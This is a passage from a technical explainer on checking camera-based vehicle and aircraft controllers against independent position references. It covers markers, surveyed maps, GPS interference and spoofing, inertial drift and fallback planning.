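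Factories avoid the weather by pointing the second camera at the floor from a few centimetres away, with its own light. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Reliable Position Determination for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2023) describes a reader that follows a tape of printed codes and locates itself to within 0.2 mm. Its field of view is 120 by 80 mm, and it can read five codes at once and tolerate gaps in the tape of up to 75 mm. The company rates its position output at SIL 3, a safety level that allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

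According to Pepperl+Fuchs' *Safety Revolutionized* (2018), the German inspection body TÜV rejected several ideas for reaching that level with a single camera before approving one. The tape carries overlapping red and blue codes, which the camera reads separately under red and blue light. Software then compares the two results, so each position is in effect based on two measurements, although both pass through the same lens.

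The SIL 3 safety rating appears to cover only the position along the tape, which is used to keep vehicles a safe distance apart. The company presents the sideways position and the angle as steering data. A monitor for cross-track error needs the sideways position, and engineers can't assume that the rating covers that measurement.

### Magnets and radio tags

Magnets in the road don't depend on light. The Japanese company Aichi Steel makes magnetic markers and a sensor that detects them from under a vehicle. Some of the markers contain a radio chip that identifies the location, such as 200 m before a motorway merge, and the company offers a buried type for roads that snowploughs scrape (Aichi Steel, 2021). A trial bus service with paying passengers used the markers in Hokkaido, where darkness and snow make image recognition unreliable (Aichi Steel, 2019). In another trial, large buses ran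 at up to 60 km/h on a bus line of the railway company JR East (Aichi Steel, 2022).

A magnet gives a position only as the vehicle passes over it. *Localization Using Global Magnetic Positioning System for Automated Driving System* (Ando, Mukumoto and colleagues, 2020) recommends a spacing of more than 2 m to limit the cost, and one trial used 10 m. At 60 km/h, a bus covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds. Over that distance, a heading uncertainty of one degree adds 0.17 m to the uncertainty in its sideways position. Aichi Steel lists a trial with an accuracy of 0.1 m, using one magnetic sensor module and an inertial unit. Together these errors come to 0.27 m, well within the 0.72 m alert limit for a car on a freeway, but the trial's accuracy is not a protection level.

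Mukumoto, Ando and Urakawa (2025), in *Development of Localization Software Using GMPSp and Release as Open Source Software*, also calculate heading from pairs of magnets and a single sensor, assuming that the vehicle drives straight between the two magnets. Steel in a bridge or a manhole cover can disturb the sensor, but there is no reason for this to coincide with glare on a camera.

### How far, how fast and how much of the marker?

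Landing pads place unusual demands on a marker, because it has to be large enough to see from high up but still fit in the picture just before touchdown. Muñoz-Salinas and colleagues put small copies of an ArUco marker inside each of its own cells, so the camera can read a small copy when the whole marker no longer fits. They compared it with a standard marker in simulation:

| Condition | Standard ArUco | Recursive ArUco |
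|---|---|---|
| Motion blur with no missed detections | Up to 10% of marker width | Up to 6% |
| Random spots covering the image | Detection falls sharply at 5 to 10% | No misses up to 30% |
| Part of the pad image outside the picture | No detections at 25% | No misses at 65% |
| Share of all tested distances and angles | 79% | 48% |

The pad image includes a white margin, so the standard marker itself had lost only a little of its area when detection stopped. The last row covers distances from 0.5 to 100 m and angles up to 80 degrees. The standard marker did better there because its larger cells are readable from further away.

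Darkness matters even when a marker is visible, because a camera needs a longer exposure in poor light, and motion during that exposure can blur the marker too much. For a 20 cm marker, a blur limit of 10 per cent of the width is 2 cm. A vehicle passing the marker at 5 m/s moves that far in 4 milliseconds, so the exposure has to be shorter than that.

The researchers also flew a drone to about 15 m above a 30 cm recursive pad and back. Detection was continuous for most of the flight but became intermittent above 14 m. The camera couldn't read the pad while the drone was on it, and near the end of the descent the camera automatically tilted forward and lost sight of it. This was a single flight in daylight, but it shows that a camera can lose sight of a marker just before touchdown even when nothing has malfunctioned.

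### What should a missing marker mean?

When one floor-code reader can't determine a position, it sends a position of 0 and a separate bit marking the value as invalid, according to its instruction manual on manuals.online. Software that ignored the bit would treat the 0 as a real location.

If the map shows no markers nearby, failing to detect one gives the monitor no information. The monitor can carry the last position forward using wheel or inertial sensors, but the protection level grows until the reference becomes unavailable. The system then has to follow its plan for losing the reference.

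Failing to detect an expected marker is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the vehicle is off course on 1 run in 1,000, and the detector misses 4 per cent of markers when the vehicle is on course, as OpenCV did in the simulations by Schroder and colleagues. If a vehicle that is off course never sees the marker, one miss raises the probability that it is off course to 2.4 per cent. Misses of two separate markers raise it to 38 per cent, and three to 94 per cent. The figures for two and three markers assume that the detector's misses are independent, which they may not be, because fog can hide three markers in a row.

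If the marker check and the network share a camera, a marker missed because of fog is still a reason to stop the network. When a large black-and-white pattern at a known place isn't visible in the image, there is little reason to trust the network's reading of a faint centreline in the same image. A floor-code reader or magnetic sensor loses its signal altogether when the vehicle drifts more than a short distance sideways, so a long gap in the signal can itself mean that the vehicle has left its path.

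### Moved and copied markers

If someone moves a marker half a metre, every position calculated from it shifts by half a metre. The code still has no wrong bits and the corners still fit, so neither test detects the change. The network, which doesn't use the marker, is still correct, but the monitor may attribute the disagreement to it.

Anyone with a printer can copy a valid code exactly, and the detector will accept the copy as readily as the original. The low false-identification rates don't cover such copies, because they apply only to accidental patterns. Ordinary mistakes have similar effects. In one simulated landing by Liang and colleagues, a drone landed on marker 3 instead of marker 0. Schroder and colleagues make their drone hover and collect several detections before it descends, which filters out brief errors but not a copied marker that stays in view.

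The best defence is to check markers against one another. Pritts and colleagues knew where each marker was fixed on their rigid panel, and any two were at least 48 mm apart. Since their system's typical error was less than 5 mm, two swapped identities would have been obvious. A monitor can likewise compare the measured distance between two visible markers with the surveyed distance. If a forklift pushes a whole rack with both markers on it, that distance doesn't change, so the monitor also needs markers on separate structures or a position carried forward from earlier positions.

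## How do errors in a surveyed map affect the check?

Any error in the map carries over in full to the calculated cross-track error, and the receiver's protection level doesn't cover it. The receiver gives only coordinates, so the monitor needs a map of the runway, lane or landing pad to tell whether they lie on a taxiway's centreline, for example, or in the grass beside it. If the map is half a metre out at some place, every vehicle that uses it gets the same error there until someone corrects the map.

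### From coordinates to cross-track error

Suppose the map stores a straight centreline as two surveyed points, A and B, with coordinates in metres east (E) and north (N). For a vehicle at P, the cross-track error is

c = [(E_P − E_A)(N_B − N_A) − (N_P − N_A)(E_B − E_A)] / L,

where L is the distance from A to B. A positive result means that the vehicle is to the right of the line for someone facing from A towards B. On a runway that runs due north, c is simply E_P − E_A. For a curved taxiway, the map stores a chain of points and the monitor uses the nearest segment. With points 10 m apart on a curve of 50 m radius, the segments run up to 0.25 m inside the real line.

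If the survey puts point A too far right by *a* metres and point B too far right by *b* metres, the line through them is off by (1 − *t*)*a* + *t*·*b* metres at a fraction *t* of the way from A to B. Between the two points, this error never exceeds the larger of the two survey errors, but beyond them it can. If the survey misplaces the ends of a 3 km runway by 1 m each, in opposite sideways directions, the extended centreline is 4.3 m off at a point 5 km before the threshold.

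Let M be a bound on the map error. The calculated cross-track error is then within PL_r + M of the true value, and the largest camera error that can pass the comparison test rises to T + PL_r + M. A state monitor must also subtract M from its distance budget.

M has to be larger than the published accuracy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/938* (2022) requires an accuracy of 1 m for runway thresholds and centreline points, and 0.5 m for taxiway centrelines. According to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 37 to Annex 15* (2013), such accuracies are at 95 per cent confidence. If survey errors follow a bell curve, an accuracy of 1 m means a standard deviation of 0.51 m, and the error exceeds 2.7 m at 1 point in 10 million. The equivalent bound for taxiway centrelines is 1.4 m. These odds are per surveyed point, not per journey, because a badly surveyed point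 is wrong on every trip.

### A 2 cm receiver with a map 50 cm out

Suppose a car's RTK position is accurate to 2 cm, but the map places the centre of the lane 50 cm too far to the right. The typical combined error is √(2² + 50²), or 50.04 cm. A perfect receiver would reduce this error by less than half a millimetre.

The table shows the effect on the comparison test, with the earlier false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for a correct map.

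| | Camera scatter 0.5 m | Camera scatter 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | 2.21 m | 0.45 m |
| False alarms with the faulty map | 1 test in 3,200 | 7 tests in 10 |
| Camera error that passes half the tests | 2.7 m | 0.95 m |

The map error makes false alarms about 30 times as frequent with the less precise camera, and engineers might attribute the increase to a poor camera. With the more precise camera, the error affects the check about as badly as the half-metre wrong fix in the earlier RTK example.

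A map error remains after the receiver restarts, unlike a wrong RTK fix. This makes it easier to find, because engineers can average the differences between camera and map that many cars record at the same place. A steady difference of half a metre shows that something is wrong there, though not necessarily with the map. Cars that use the same network may all misread the same worn marking, so someone has to measure the road to find out whether the map is wrong.

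### Coordinate frames and heights

A map can be half a metre or more out even if the surveyor made no mistake. Australia's tectonic plate moves about 7 cm a year. The country's older coordinate frame, GDA94, moves with the plate, so each point keeps the coordinates it had at the start of 1994. Satellite positions refer to a global frame, and Geoscience Australia's *Geocentric Datum of Australia 2020 (GDA2020)* puts the difference between the two at about 1.8 m by 2020. A car that compared a current global position with a GDA94 map could appear to be in the wrong lane.

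The newer frame, GDA2020, uses positions as of 1 January 2020. At the same rate of movement, it is almost half a metre out by December 2026, which is the error in the worked example. The direction of the road determines how much of that is cross-track error.

With RTK, the source of the corrections determines whether the mismatch appears. If the base station's coordinates are in GDA2020, the car's are too, and they fit the map. If the receiver loses contact with the base station and switches to a correction service that uses the global frame, its reported position jumps by half a metre. The monitor therefore needs the frame and date of every position as well as those of the map.

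ICAO requires states to publish aeronautical coordinates in WGS-84, the frame used by GPS. For precise uses, it recommends attaching the date for which the coordinates hold. States must put an asterisk beside coordinates converted to WGS-84 from a survey that wasn't accurate enough. Software that imports only the numbers would lose that warning.

Heights can go wrong by much more. A satellite receiver calculates height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical approximation of the Earth's shape, but aviation publishes heights above mean sea level. The gap between the two surfaces, called the geoid undulation, reaches roughly 100 m in some parts of the world. An aircraft's height above the runway threshold is

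height above threshold = h − (H + N),

where h is the aircraft's height above the ellipsoid, H is the threshold's height above sea level and N is the undulation there. If N is 40 m and the software leaves it out, the aircraft seems 40 m higher than it is. A camera that measured the height correctly would then appear to be 40 m too low. On a 3-degree approach, that is equivalent to an error of about 760 m along the path. For precision approaches, the European Commission requires the undulation at the threshold to be accurate to 0.25 m.

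### A threshold that has moved

An accurate map can also go out of date. Suppose construction work closes the first 300 m of a runway and the airport moves the landing threshold by that distance. The centreline has not moved, so the cross-track check still works. But the approach path calculated from the old map is now 16 m too low, and a camera-based controller that correctly follows the new markings will appear to be flying 16 m too high.

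ICAO requires states to send notice of certain planned changes early enough that it arrives at least 28 days before they take effect, and recommends 56 days for major changes. Official data can still lag behind, as happened with Munich's localizer antennas. A closure at short notice may reach the crew only as a text message, which doesn't update the map stored in the monitor.

### How aviation protects its data

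For navigation data, integrity means assurance that nobody has lost or altered a value since its origin or its last authorised change. ICAO divides data into three classes according to the danger that a corrupted value would create. Each class once had a numerical limit:

| Class | Chance that corrupted data would put a flight at severe risk | Former integrity level | Examples in the European rules |
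|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | High | 1 in 100 million | Runway threshold and centreline points |
| Essential | Low | 1 in 100,000 | Taxiway centreline, runway width |
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 1,000 | Runway bearing, distance of a displaced threshold |

The 2013 amendment replaced these figures with requirements for processing procedures. For routine data, the procedures must avoid corruption throughout. For essential data, they must ensure that corruption does not occur at any stage. For critical data, they must also deal fully with every risk identified in a thorough analysis of the system.

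The old figures still help in judging whether a class is strict enough for a monitor. Suppose a taxi route uses 200 centreline points, each with the "essential" class's 1 in 100,000 chance of being corrupted. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 1 in 500, which is 20,000 times an allowed risk of 1 in 10 million. Software can reject a point that lies a kilometre from its neighbours, but a one-metre shift would look plausible. A company that wants to use taxiway data in an automatic monitor would therefore need more protection than the "essential" class implies.

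The classes also affect the choice of data. Two critical centreline points are a better basis for drawing the runway centreline than one threshold and the bearing, because the bearing is only routine data and charts print it to the nearest degree. Rounding by half a degree would put the line 26 m off at the far end of a 3 km runway. Coordinates should also come from the published data rather than a chart. The published threshold position has a resolution of a hundredth of an arc-second, or about 31 cm of latitude, while the chart rounds it to a whole second, which can move it by 15 m.

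ICAO requires electronic data sets to carry a 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from the data and used to detect later changes. Random corruption would leave this number unchanged only about 1 time in 4.3 billion. But if someone mistypes a coordinate before the software calculates the number, the check will not detect the error.

In 2010 the European Commission found that data in Europe did not always meet accuracy and integrity requirements, and that manual, paper-based work created significant opportunities for error. EUROCONTROL (2018), which coordinates European air traffic management, notes that wrong data are rarely the only cause of an accident. It cites the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, as a case where inconsistent data contributed to the pilots' confusion.

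EUROCONTROL's specification covers data only up to publication, and it warns that compliance doesn't establish that a particular use is safe. Makers of a monitor have to set their own requirements for handling the data after that. *New Publication* (2025), from EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, announces a revised standard, ED-77B, to help users of navigation databases set these requirements.

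### Map errors that the comparison cannot detect

Some vision systems find the corners of a runway in an image and calculate the aircraft's position from their surveyed coordinates. They may rely on the same survey as the satellite monitor. Let *x* be the true offset from the centreline, m_L the sideways error in the mapped corners and m_C the sideways error in the mapped centreline. The two calculated offsets are

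camera: x + e_c + m_L − m_C

satellite: x + e_r − m_C

and their difference is

d = e_c − e_r + m_L.

If the runway corners on the map are right but the stored centreline is 2 m off, both sources give an offset that is wrong by 2 m. The errors cancel in the comparison, so the test passes. The test also passes after the threshold has moved if the camera identifies the ends of the pavement, because both sources locate the aircraft correctly but measure its distance to a threshold that is no longer in use.

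An error in the corners shows up in the difference, but the monitor may attribute it to the wrong source. If the survey has shifted the whole runway by 2 m, m_L and m_C are equal, so the camera's offset is correct and the satellite's is wrong, but the monitor would attribute the error to the camera. The test also misses this error if the RTK base station has the same 2 m shift, because e_r then cancels m_L. In that case, if the centreline comes from another survey that is correct, both offsets will agree but be wrong by 2 m.

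The centreline error also cancels if the monitor uses the same faulty map that supplied the network's training labels, because the labels and the monitor's calculation both equal x − m_C, apart from noise.

Varied training data reduce this risk. If the engineers use 25 runways whose maps have unrelated errors of about 0.5 m, the average error is about 0.1 m. The network might still learn each runway's error if it can recognise the runway. Images from both directions of travel also help, because an offset caused by plate motion lies to the right of an aircraft travelling in one direction and to the left in the other.

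A direct measurement on the pavement will reveal either fault. Engineers can park the vehicle with its nose wheel on the painted line and read the cross-track error that the monitor calculates. If it isn't close to zero, the receiver, the map or the measured antenna position is wrong. They can repeat this at several places and after each new release of the map.

### Super Cruise

General Motors (GM) uses a surveyed map in Super Cruise, which steers a car while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) reports nearly 750,000 equipped vehicles. GM's *On the job* (2025) explains that a supplier scans the roads with survey-grade lidar and builds the basic map. GM then converts the map into a form the car can use, removes roads that don't meet its requirements, and sends the result to the cars by radio.

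GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features* describes how vehicles of the 2021 and 2022 model years use GPS with real-time corrections to locate the car on the map and a camera behind the windscreen to find the lane markings. GM's product manager David Craig says the company allows hands-free driving "when the maps and the sensors agree". The check therefore compares the two, and the driver takes over if they disagree.

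The independence of the comparison depends on how the car finds its position. According to GM's 2026 description, the car locates itself precisely by matching the map against what its sensors detect. If that matching uses the camera, some of the camera's errors could enter the position used to check it. GM's documents don't give how much disagreement the system tolerates or how often it misses errors, so they show that the principle is widely used but not that it is reliable.

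Around 1 October 2020, Super Cruise began to switch off shortly after drivers engaged it in Texas, Arizona and Iowa. GM's *Super Cruise Disengages Shortly After Engagement* (2020) attributes this to an error in the latest map and says a corrected version will be available from 23 October. The fault made the system unavailable for about three weeks, which is far safer than steering by a wrong map.

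GM also limits the map's age. OnStar, its connected-services business, says it issues updates quarterly, and it disables Super Cruise if a car has not completed one within seven months. An ordinary setting can stop the updates. GM's *Bolt EUV with Super Cruise Digital Map Control Module* (2023) traces outdated maps to owners who had turned off sharing for the car's wireless hotspot.

An age limit on the map reduces the risk from roadworks, but much of the risk remains. Suppose the lanes on a driver's route change once every two years on average. If each quarterly update included every change so far, the map would be out of date about 6 per cent of the time. A map seven months old would have about a 25 per cent chance of being out of date. GMC, a GM brand, tells drivers not to use the system in construction zones.

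### A missing road edge

A driverless taxi run by Waymo crashed where its map lacked a feature. The empty car was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix on 21 May 2024 when it hit a wooden utility pole. The Robot Report gives the speed as 8 mph (13 km/h) and adds that the poles stood level with the road, not on a kerb.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for a car to hit a pole. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score, a measure of how much harm hitting it would do. The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

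Centimetre-accurate coordinates would not have prevented the collision, because the car would have been exactly at its planned position. Survey accuracy figures and checks for corrupted data don't help either, because they apply only to features that are in the map. Engineers need a separate check that the map is complete.

Waymo recalled all 672 driverless vehicles, updated the software's response to poles, and added hard road edges to the map where they were missing. Every car had both changes by 6 June, 16 days after the collision. The two changes protect against the same danger in different ways, so avoiding a pole that is missing from a map no longer depends on a low-scoring perception system.

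Temporary changes are harder to map in time. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. In May, seven more entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and attributes the problem to failures to recognise the zones and to the priority given to avoiding other hazards. It doesn't name the map as a cause, but the remedy includes both new software and better advance identification of planned zones, so Waymo no longer relies on the car's sensors alone to find them.

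### Detecting an outdated map

Researchers are trying to find map changes automatically using sensors on passing vehicles. *RTMap* (2025) presents a system that locates a car, builds a map and detects changes at the same time. It combines data from several drives along the same road and estimates the uncertainty of each mapped feature. *SceneEdited* (2025) provides a city-scale test set with outdated and current three-dimensional maps, along with current images and lidar scans.

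*SceneEdited* also points out that detecting a change isn't enough to correct a map. A camera may show that a kerb has moved without showing precisely where it is now, and images may be poorly aligned with the map. Detection alone is still valuable to a monitor, which can treat that stretch of road as unmapped until someone surveys it.

A camera can safely withdraw part of the monitor's map, but letting it correct the map automatically would be riskier. If the network repeatedly misplaces a lane and the updating system accepts that position, the map will contain the same error. The comparison test will then pass, even though the satellite receiver and the original survey were both right. *RTMap* estimates the car's position and the map in one framework, which makes this kind of shared error harder to rule out. Replacements for withdrawn parts of the map should therefore come only from an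 independent survey.

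## What should the system do when the reference is lost?

When a monitor loses its position reference, it can no longer check the camera's output, even if the camera is working perfectly. The system therefore needs a fallback that works without the reference, such as braking. It can delay the fallback only while another sensor keeps the position error within limits. With a modest inertial sensor, that is often less than half a minute.

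### Absent, unusable or wrong

A reference is absent when it delivers no position. This happens to satellite navigation in tunnels and near jammers, which are transmitters that drown out the satellite signals. A simple timer can detect the absence. ArduPilot's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection* describes a drone autopilot that triggers its failsafe once the position has been missing or erratic for at least five seconds. The delay keeps the autopilot from reacting to brief gaps, but a drone flying at 5 m/s travels 25 m in that time.

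A reference is unusable when it still delivers a position but also signals that the position should not be relied on. The signal may be a protection level above the alert limit, an invalid-data bit or an ILS flag in the cockpit. If the only problem is a larger protection level, the monitor can still use the position for coarser checks, such as whether the aircraft is approaching the right runway.

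A reference is most dangerous when it is wrong but plausible. A wrong RTK fix, a reflected satellite signal or an ILS beam bent by a passing aircraft can each produce a normal-looking position without warning. Nothing then triggers the plan for losing the reference, so the monitor can find the fault only by comparing the reference with other sensors.

Someone can also deliberately create a plausible false position by transmitting imitation satellite signals, which is called spoofing. If the false position moves away from the true one by 10 cm each second, it is 3 m off after 30 seconds without ever jumping. A simple comparison then counts the 3 m difference as camera error, even though the camera is healthy. If the camera is also wrong by 3 m in the same direction, the two agree and the camera passes the test. Murphy's *GNSS RFI* (2026), a Boeing presentation on radio interference, notes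 that some aircraft systems compare GPS with other sensors. Engineers designed those checks for signal failures, though, and nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) reports that the US Army put powerful jammers around White Sands Missile Range so that false signals from its tests would not mislead civilian aircraft. A jammed receiver has no position instead of a wrong one, and it can at least detect the loss.

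### How common is interference?

Airlines recorded 57.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, about twice the 2021 rate of 28.1. Most of the increase came in 2024, when the rate rose from 39.9 to 56.1. These figures come from the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association, and the 2025 figure is provisional.

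Boeing's figures are higher. Murphy reports that about 30 per cent of 305,510 flights by 886 Boeing 777s and 787s between June 2024 and May 2025 had GPS symptoms. Boeing counts false positions and times as well as lost signals, and its long-range aircraft probably cross more of the affected regions. The rate varied by region, reaching 77 per cent in the airspace around Ankara and 52 per cent around Helsinki.

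Newer data, from August 2025 to January 2026, show how often the symptoms occur together. Thomas, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*, sort them into lost signals, position errors, and wrong dates or times:

| Symptoms on the flight | Share of affected flights | Both receivers fully recovered before landing |
|---|---|---|
| All three | about 31% | 37% |
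| Lost signal only | about 28% | nearly 81% |

The article gives the 31 per cent as a share of flights, but the context suggests that it means affected flights. If so, no more than about 75 per cent of all affected flights can have recovered fully, even if every flight outside the table did. Murphy's figure for the earlier period was 92 per cent. Either recovery has become less common or the two counts are based on different definitions of it.

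A monitor can't assume that the reference will return before landing. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. Wrong satellite times are a separate danger if the monitor uses them to match positions with camera images, so it should time both with its own clock.

### Conditions that affect the camera as well

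Losing the reference matters most when the same condition has also disabled the camera.

| Condition | Camera-based controller | Satellite positioning and RTK | ILS | Marker read by a camera | Fails together with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses distant features | No effect | No effect | Readable only at close range | Marker |
| Darkness | Sees little without lights | No effect | No effect | Needs its own light | Unlit marker |
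| Low sun | Glare and long shadows | No effect | No effect | Glare can hide it | Marker read by the same camera |
| Tunnel | Sudden change of light, repetitive walls | No signal | Not available | Works if lit | Satellite, mainly at the entrance and exit |
| Tall buildings | Deep shadows, hidden landmarks | Blocked and reflected signals, lost RTK fixes | Possible distortion near the antennas | Little effect | Satellite, in deep shadow |
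| Interference on satellite frequencies | No direct effect | Absent or false position | No direct effect | No effect | None |

The table omits the surveyed map because these conditions don't change it.

Suppose a camera is unusable 1 per cent of the time and a satellite receiver 5 per cent. If the causes were unrelated, both would be unusable 0.05 per cent of the time. If half of the camera's unusable time came at tunnel entrances, where the receiver also loses its signal, the figure would be more than 0.5 per cent, at least ten times as high. Engineers therefore have to measure how often both fail at once on the intended route instead of multiplying the two averages.

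### When to fall back

The system can fall back at once, slow down, continue for a limited time, or refuse to start unless it expects the reference to stay available. The choice depends partly on why the reference was lost. Jamming, for example, is not evidence of a camera fault. In the earlier example, the camera failed on 1 two-minute run in 1,000, which gives it a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing in the next 30 seconds. At that rate, an immediate fallback is worthwhile only if an unchecked camera failure would do at least about 4,000 times as much harm as a needless fallback. Stopping on an empty taxiway may meet that condition, but a go-around in busy airspace may not. By contrast, losing a marker in fog justifies falling back at once.

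Slowing down lets a taxiing aircraft tolerate a less certain position. In the earlier budget, with a lateral limit of 10 m and a 2-second time to alert, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s had 6.1 m left for its offset and the protection level together. At 2.5 m/s it has 8.6 m. Slowing down helps if the protection level has grown from 2 to 7 m, but not if the aircraft has no position at all.

Refusing to start a manoeuvre works best when the loss is predictable. Operators can calculate satellite positions in advance, find tunnels on a map and read official notices of planned jamming, but they can't forecast an unannounced jammer. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 report from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, finds that the FAA lacks real-time monitoring and can investigate interference only after someone reports it. In 2022, interference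 around Dallas airport delayed more than 230 departures. Forecasts therefore reduce the number of losses during a manoeuvre, but the system still needs a plan for the rest.

### Continuing on inertial sensors

An accelerometer measures acceleration. Software adds the measurements up once to get velocity and again to get position, so a constant bias *b* produces a position error that grows with the square of time. Any velocity error δv at the moment of the loss adds to it:

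position error after *t* seconds = δv·t + ½·b·t².

A bias of 0.01 m/s² gives an error of 4.5 m after 30 seconds.

| Time since the loss | From a bias of 0.01 m/s² | From a velocity error of 0.1 m/s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| 20 s | 2 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| 30 s | 4.5 m | 3 m | 7.5 m |
| 60 s | 18 m | 6 m | 24 m |
| 120 s | 72 m | 12 m | 84 m |

An error of only 0.06 degrees in the software's estimate of the vehicle's tilt creates a bias of this size, because the software then treats about 0.01 m/s² of gravity as sideways acceleration.

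Suppose the taxiing aircraft is 1 m from the centreline and its last protection level was 1.6 m. Of the 6.1 m available, 3.5 m remains for drift, which is enough for about 18 seconds, or 90 m of taxiing. The aircraft must start braking by then. This treats the two inertial errors as upper limits. If the bias of 0.01 m/s² were instead one standard deviation, a bound with a 1 in 10 million risk of being exceeded would have to be about 5.3 times as large. The bound on drift from the bias alone would then be 24 m after 30 seconds.

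Wheel sensors help a ground vehicle because their error grows with distance and stops growing when the vehicle stops. At 5 m/s, a heading error of one degree adds 2.6 m of sideways position error in 30 seconds.

Engineers also have to check which sensors keep the position valid during the outage. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for a widely used drone autopilot, describes a time limit for flying on inertial sensors alone, counted from the last measurement by any sensor that limits velocity drift. These sensors include optical flow and visual-inertial odometry, which estimate motion from camera images. A drone can therefore lose GPS and still have a valid position that depends on a camera. A monitor that used this position to check a camera-based controller would no longer have an independent reference.

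### A budget for needless fallbacks

An outage rate shows how often a cautious policy would interrupt a healthy camera. Suppose an average flight lasts 150 minutes, the camera guides the last two, and GPS losses are equally likely at any time. With IATA's 57.1 losses per 1,000 flights, the chance of a loss during the camera-guided approach is

0.0571 × 2/150 = 0.00076, or about 1 in 1,300.

If every loss triggered a go-around, interference alone would cause about 12 times as many interruptions as the ICAO continuity limit for Category I approaches allows.

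Suppose the operator accepts one needless go-around in 5,000 approaches. Because outages can last more than half an hour, assume that GPS doesn't return before landing. Inertial sensors that can take over for 30 seconds prevent a go-around only if GPS is lost in the last 30 seconds before landing. This reduces the rate of go-arounds to about 1 in 1,750. To reach 1 in 5,000, the sensors would have to last 88 seconds. In that time the errors in the table would grow to about 48 m, beyond the 40 m horizontal alert limit, so this operator needs better inertial sensors or another reference, such as an ILS.

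The operator could instead let the camera continue unchecked for 30 seconds before going around. The chance that GPS is lost and the camera then fails within those 30 seconds is 0.00076 × 1/4,000, or about 1.9 in 10 million per approach. That is nearly all of the 2 in 10 million that ICAO allows for a Category I approach, and a 60-second wait would exceed that limit. The calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated and uses an invented camera failure rate.

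GPS can also be lost before an approach begins. If each loss lasted 30 minutes, about 1.1 per cent of approaches would start during one. The crew would then use another approach method from the beginning, which is safer than changing halfway. All these averages understate the problem in places such as Ankara and overstate it where interference is rare.

### Fallbacks that need the lost reference

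The hardest problem is a fallback that depends on the reference, because the system loses both together. If a drone in autonomous flight loses its position, PX4 first tries to return it to its home position, which requires a valid global position. If that isn't possible, it tries a controlled landing, which requires a local position. According to PX4's *Descend Mode (Multicopter)*, the last resort is to descend while controlling only the drone's attitude (its tilt and orientation), so the drone drifts with the wind. If it descends from 30 m at 1 m/s and drifts at 3 m/s, it lands 90 m from where the descent began.

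Losing the position reference can also disable functions that depend on it less obviously. PX4 can send a drone home when the battery has just enough charge left for the trip. Without a valid global position, this function never triggers and gives no warning that it is inactive. For airliners, IATA lists loss of terrain warnings, false "pull up" commands and loss of runway-overrun protection among the possible effects of GPS interference. A crew that goes around near mountains because GPS has failed may therefore lose the terrain warnings too.

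| Fallback | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Braking in a straight line | Brakes and a way to keep straight | Traffic behind, or stopping on an active runway |
| Go-around | Attitude, airspeed, height and engine power, then navigation for the rest of the route | Terrain, traffic, and having to land later |
| Return to base | Position for the whole journey and enough fuel or charge | Impossible if the only source of position has failed |
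| Uncontrolled descent of a drone | Attitude | Landing on people, roads or water |

Braking depends least on the reference, and it ends with the vehicle at rest. A go-around can begin without a position, but the aircraft still has to find its way to another landing, though this takes less accuracy than the landing itself. With the errors in the table, an inertial position would take more than five minutes to drift 556 m, the alert limit for a non-precision approach. The crew can use that time to reach another radio aid or ask a controller for directions. Returning to base is a good response to a camera failure if GPS still works, but a poor one to the loss of GPS.

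### Planning a way out in advance

Sinha and colleagues gave this problem a formal treatment in 2023. They divide the available information into the camera network's estimate, which may fail badly, and a fallback measurement *y* that stays accurate:

y = g(x).

Here *x* is the vehicle's full state, such as its position and speed, and *g* selects *y*, the part that the remaining sensors can measure. The fallback can use only *y*. In the simulation of a taxiing aircraft, *y* is the speed from internal sensors, and the fallback is to brake to a stop.

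The fallback must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely using only *y*. Examples of such states are an aircraft that has stopped and a drone that has landed away from a road. At every step the controller plans two paths, one towards the goal and one into the recovery set. Both begin with the same command, so if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the vehicle is still on the safe path.

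Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that lost its vision while landing. Their controller made the drone abandon the landing and fly into open space, while a controller that assumed vision would always work made it crash. In another simulation, a drone crossing a road slowed down and kept the landing area on the near side within reach until it could safely reach the one on the far side. Both simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

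The guarantee relies on *y* being accurate at all times. If engineers include a GPS position in *y*, the guarantee no longer holds when GPS fails. They should include only measurements that stay accurate during the loss they are planning for. A system that can lose either the camera or GPS needs a safe path for each case and, if both can fail together, one that uses neither.

### Three states for a road tunnel

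The loss of satellite positioning in a road tunnel is predictable, but inertial sensors can replace it only briefly. With the inertial errors in the table, a car that enters with a perfectly known position reaches the alert limit of 0.72 m lateral error after about 5.6 seconds, or about 110 m at 20 m/s.

*Beyond Dead Reckoning* proposes extending coverage with roadside cameras, the car's own motion sensors, a surveyed map and an optical fibre that detects the vibrations of passing vehicles. The system would send the car a position, its uncertainty and a time limit for using it. The paper defines three states:

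| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Protection level no greater than the alert limit, and all checks pass |
| Degraded | Protection level above the alert limit, or too few useful measurements |
| Fallback | Invalid vehicle identity, timing or error bound |

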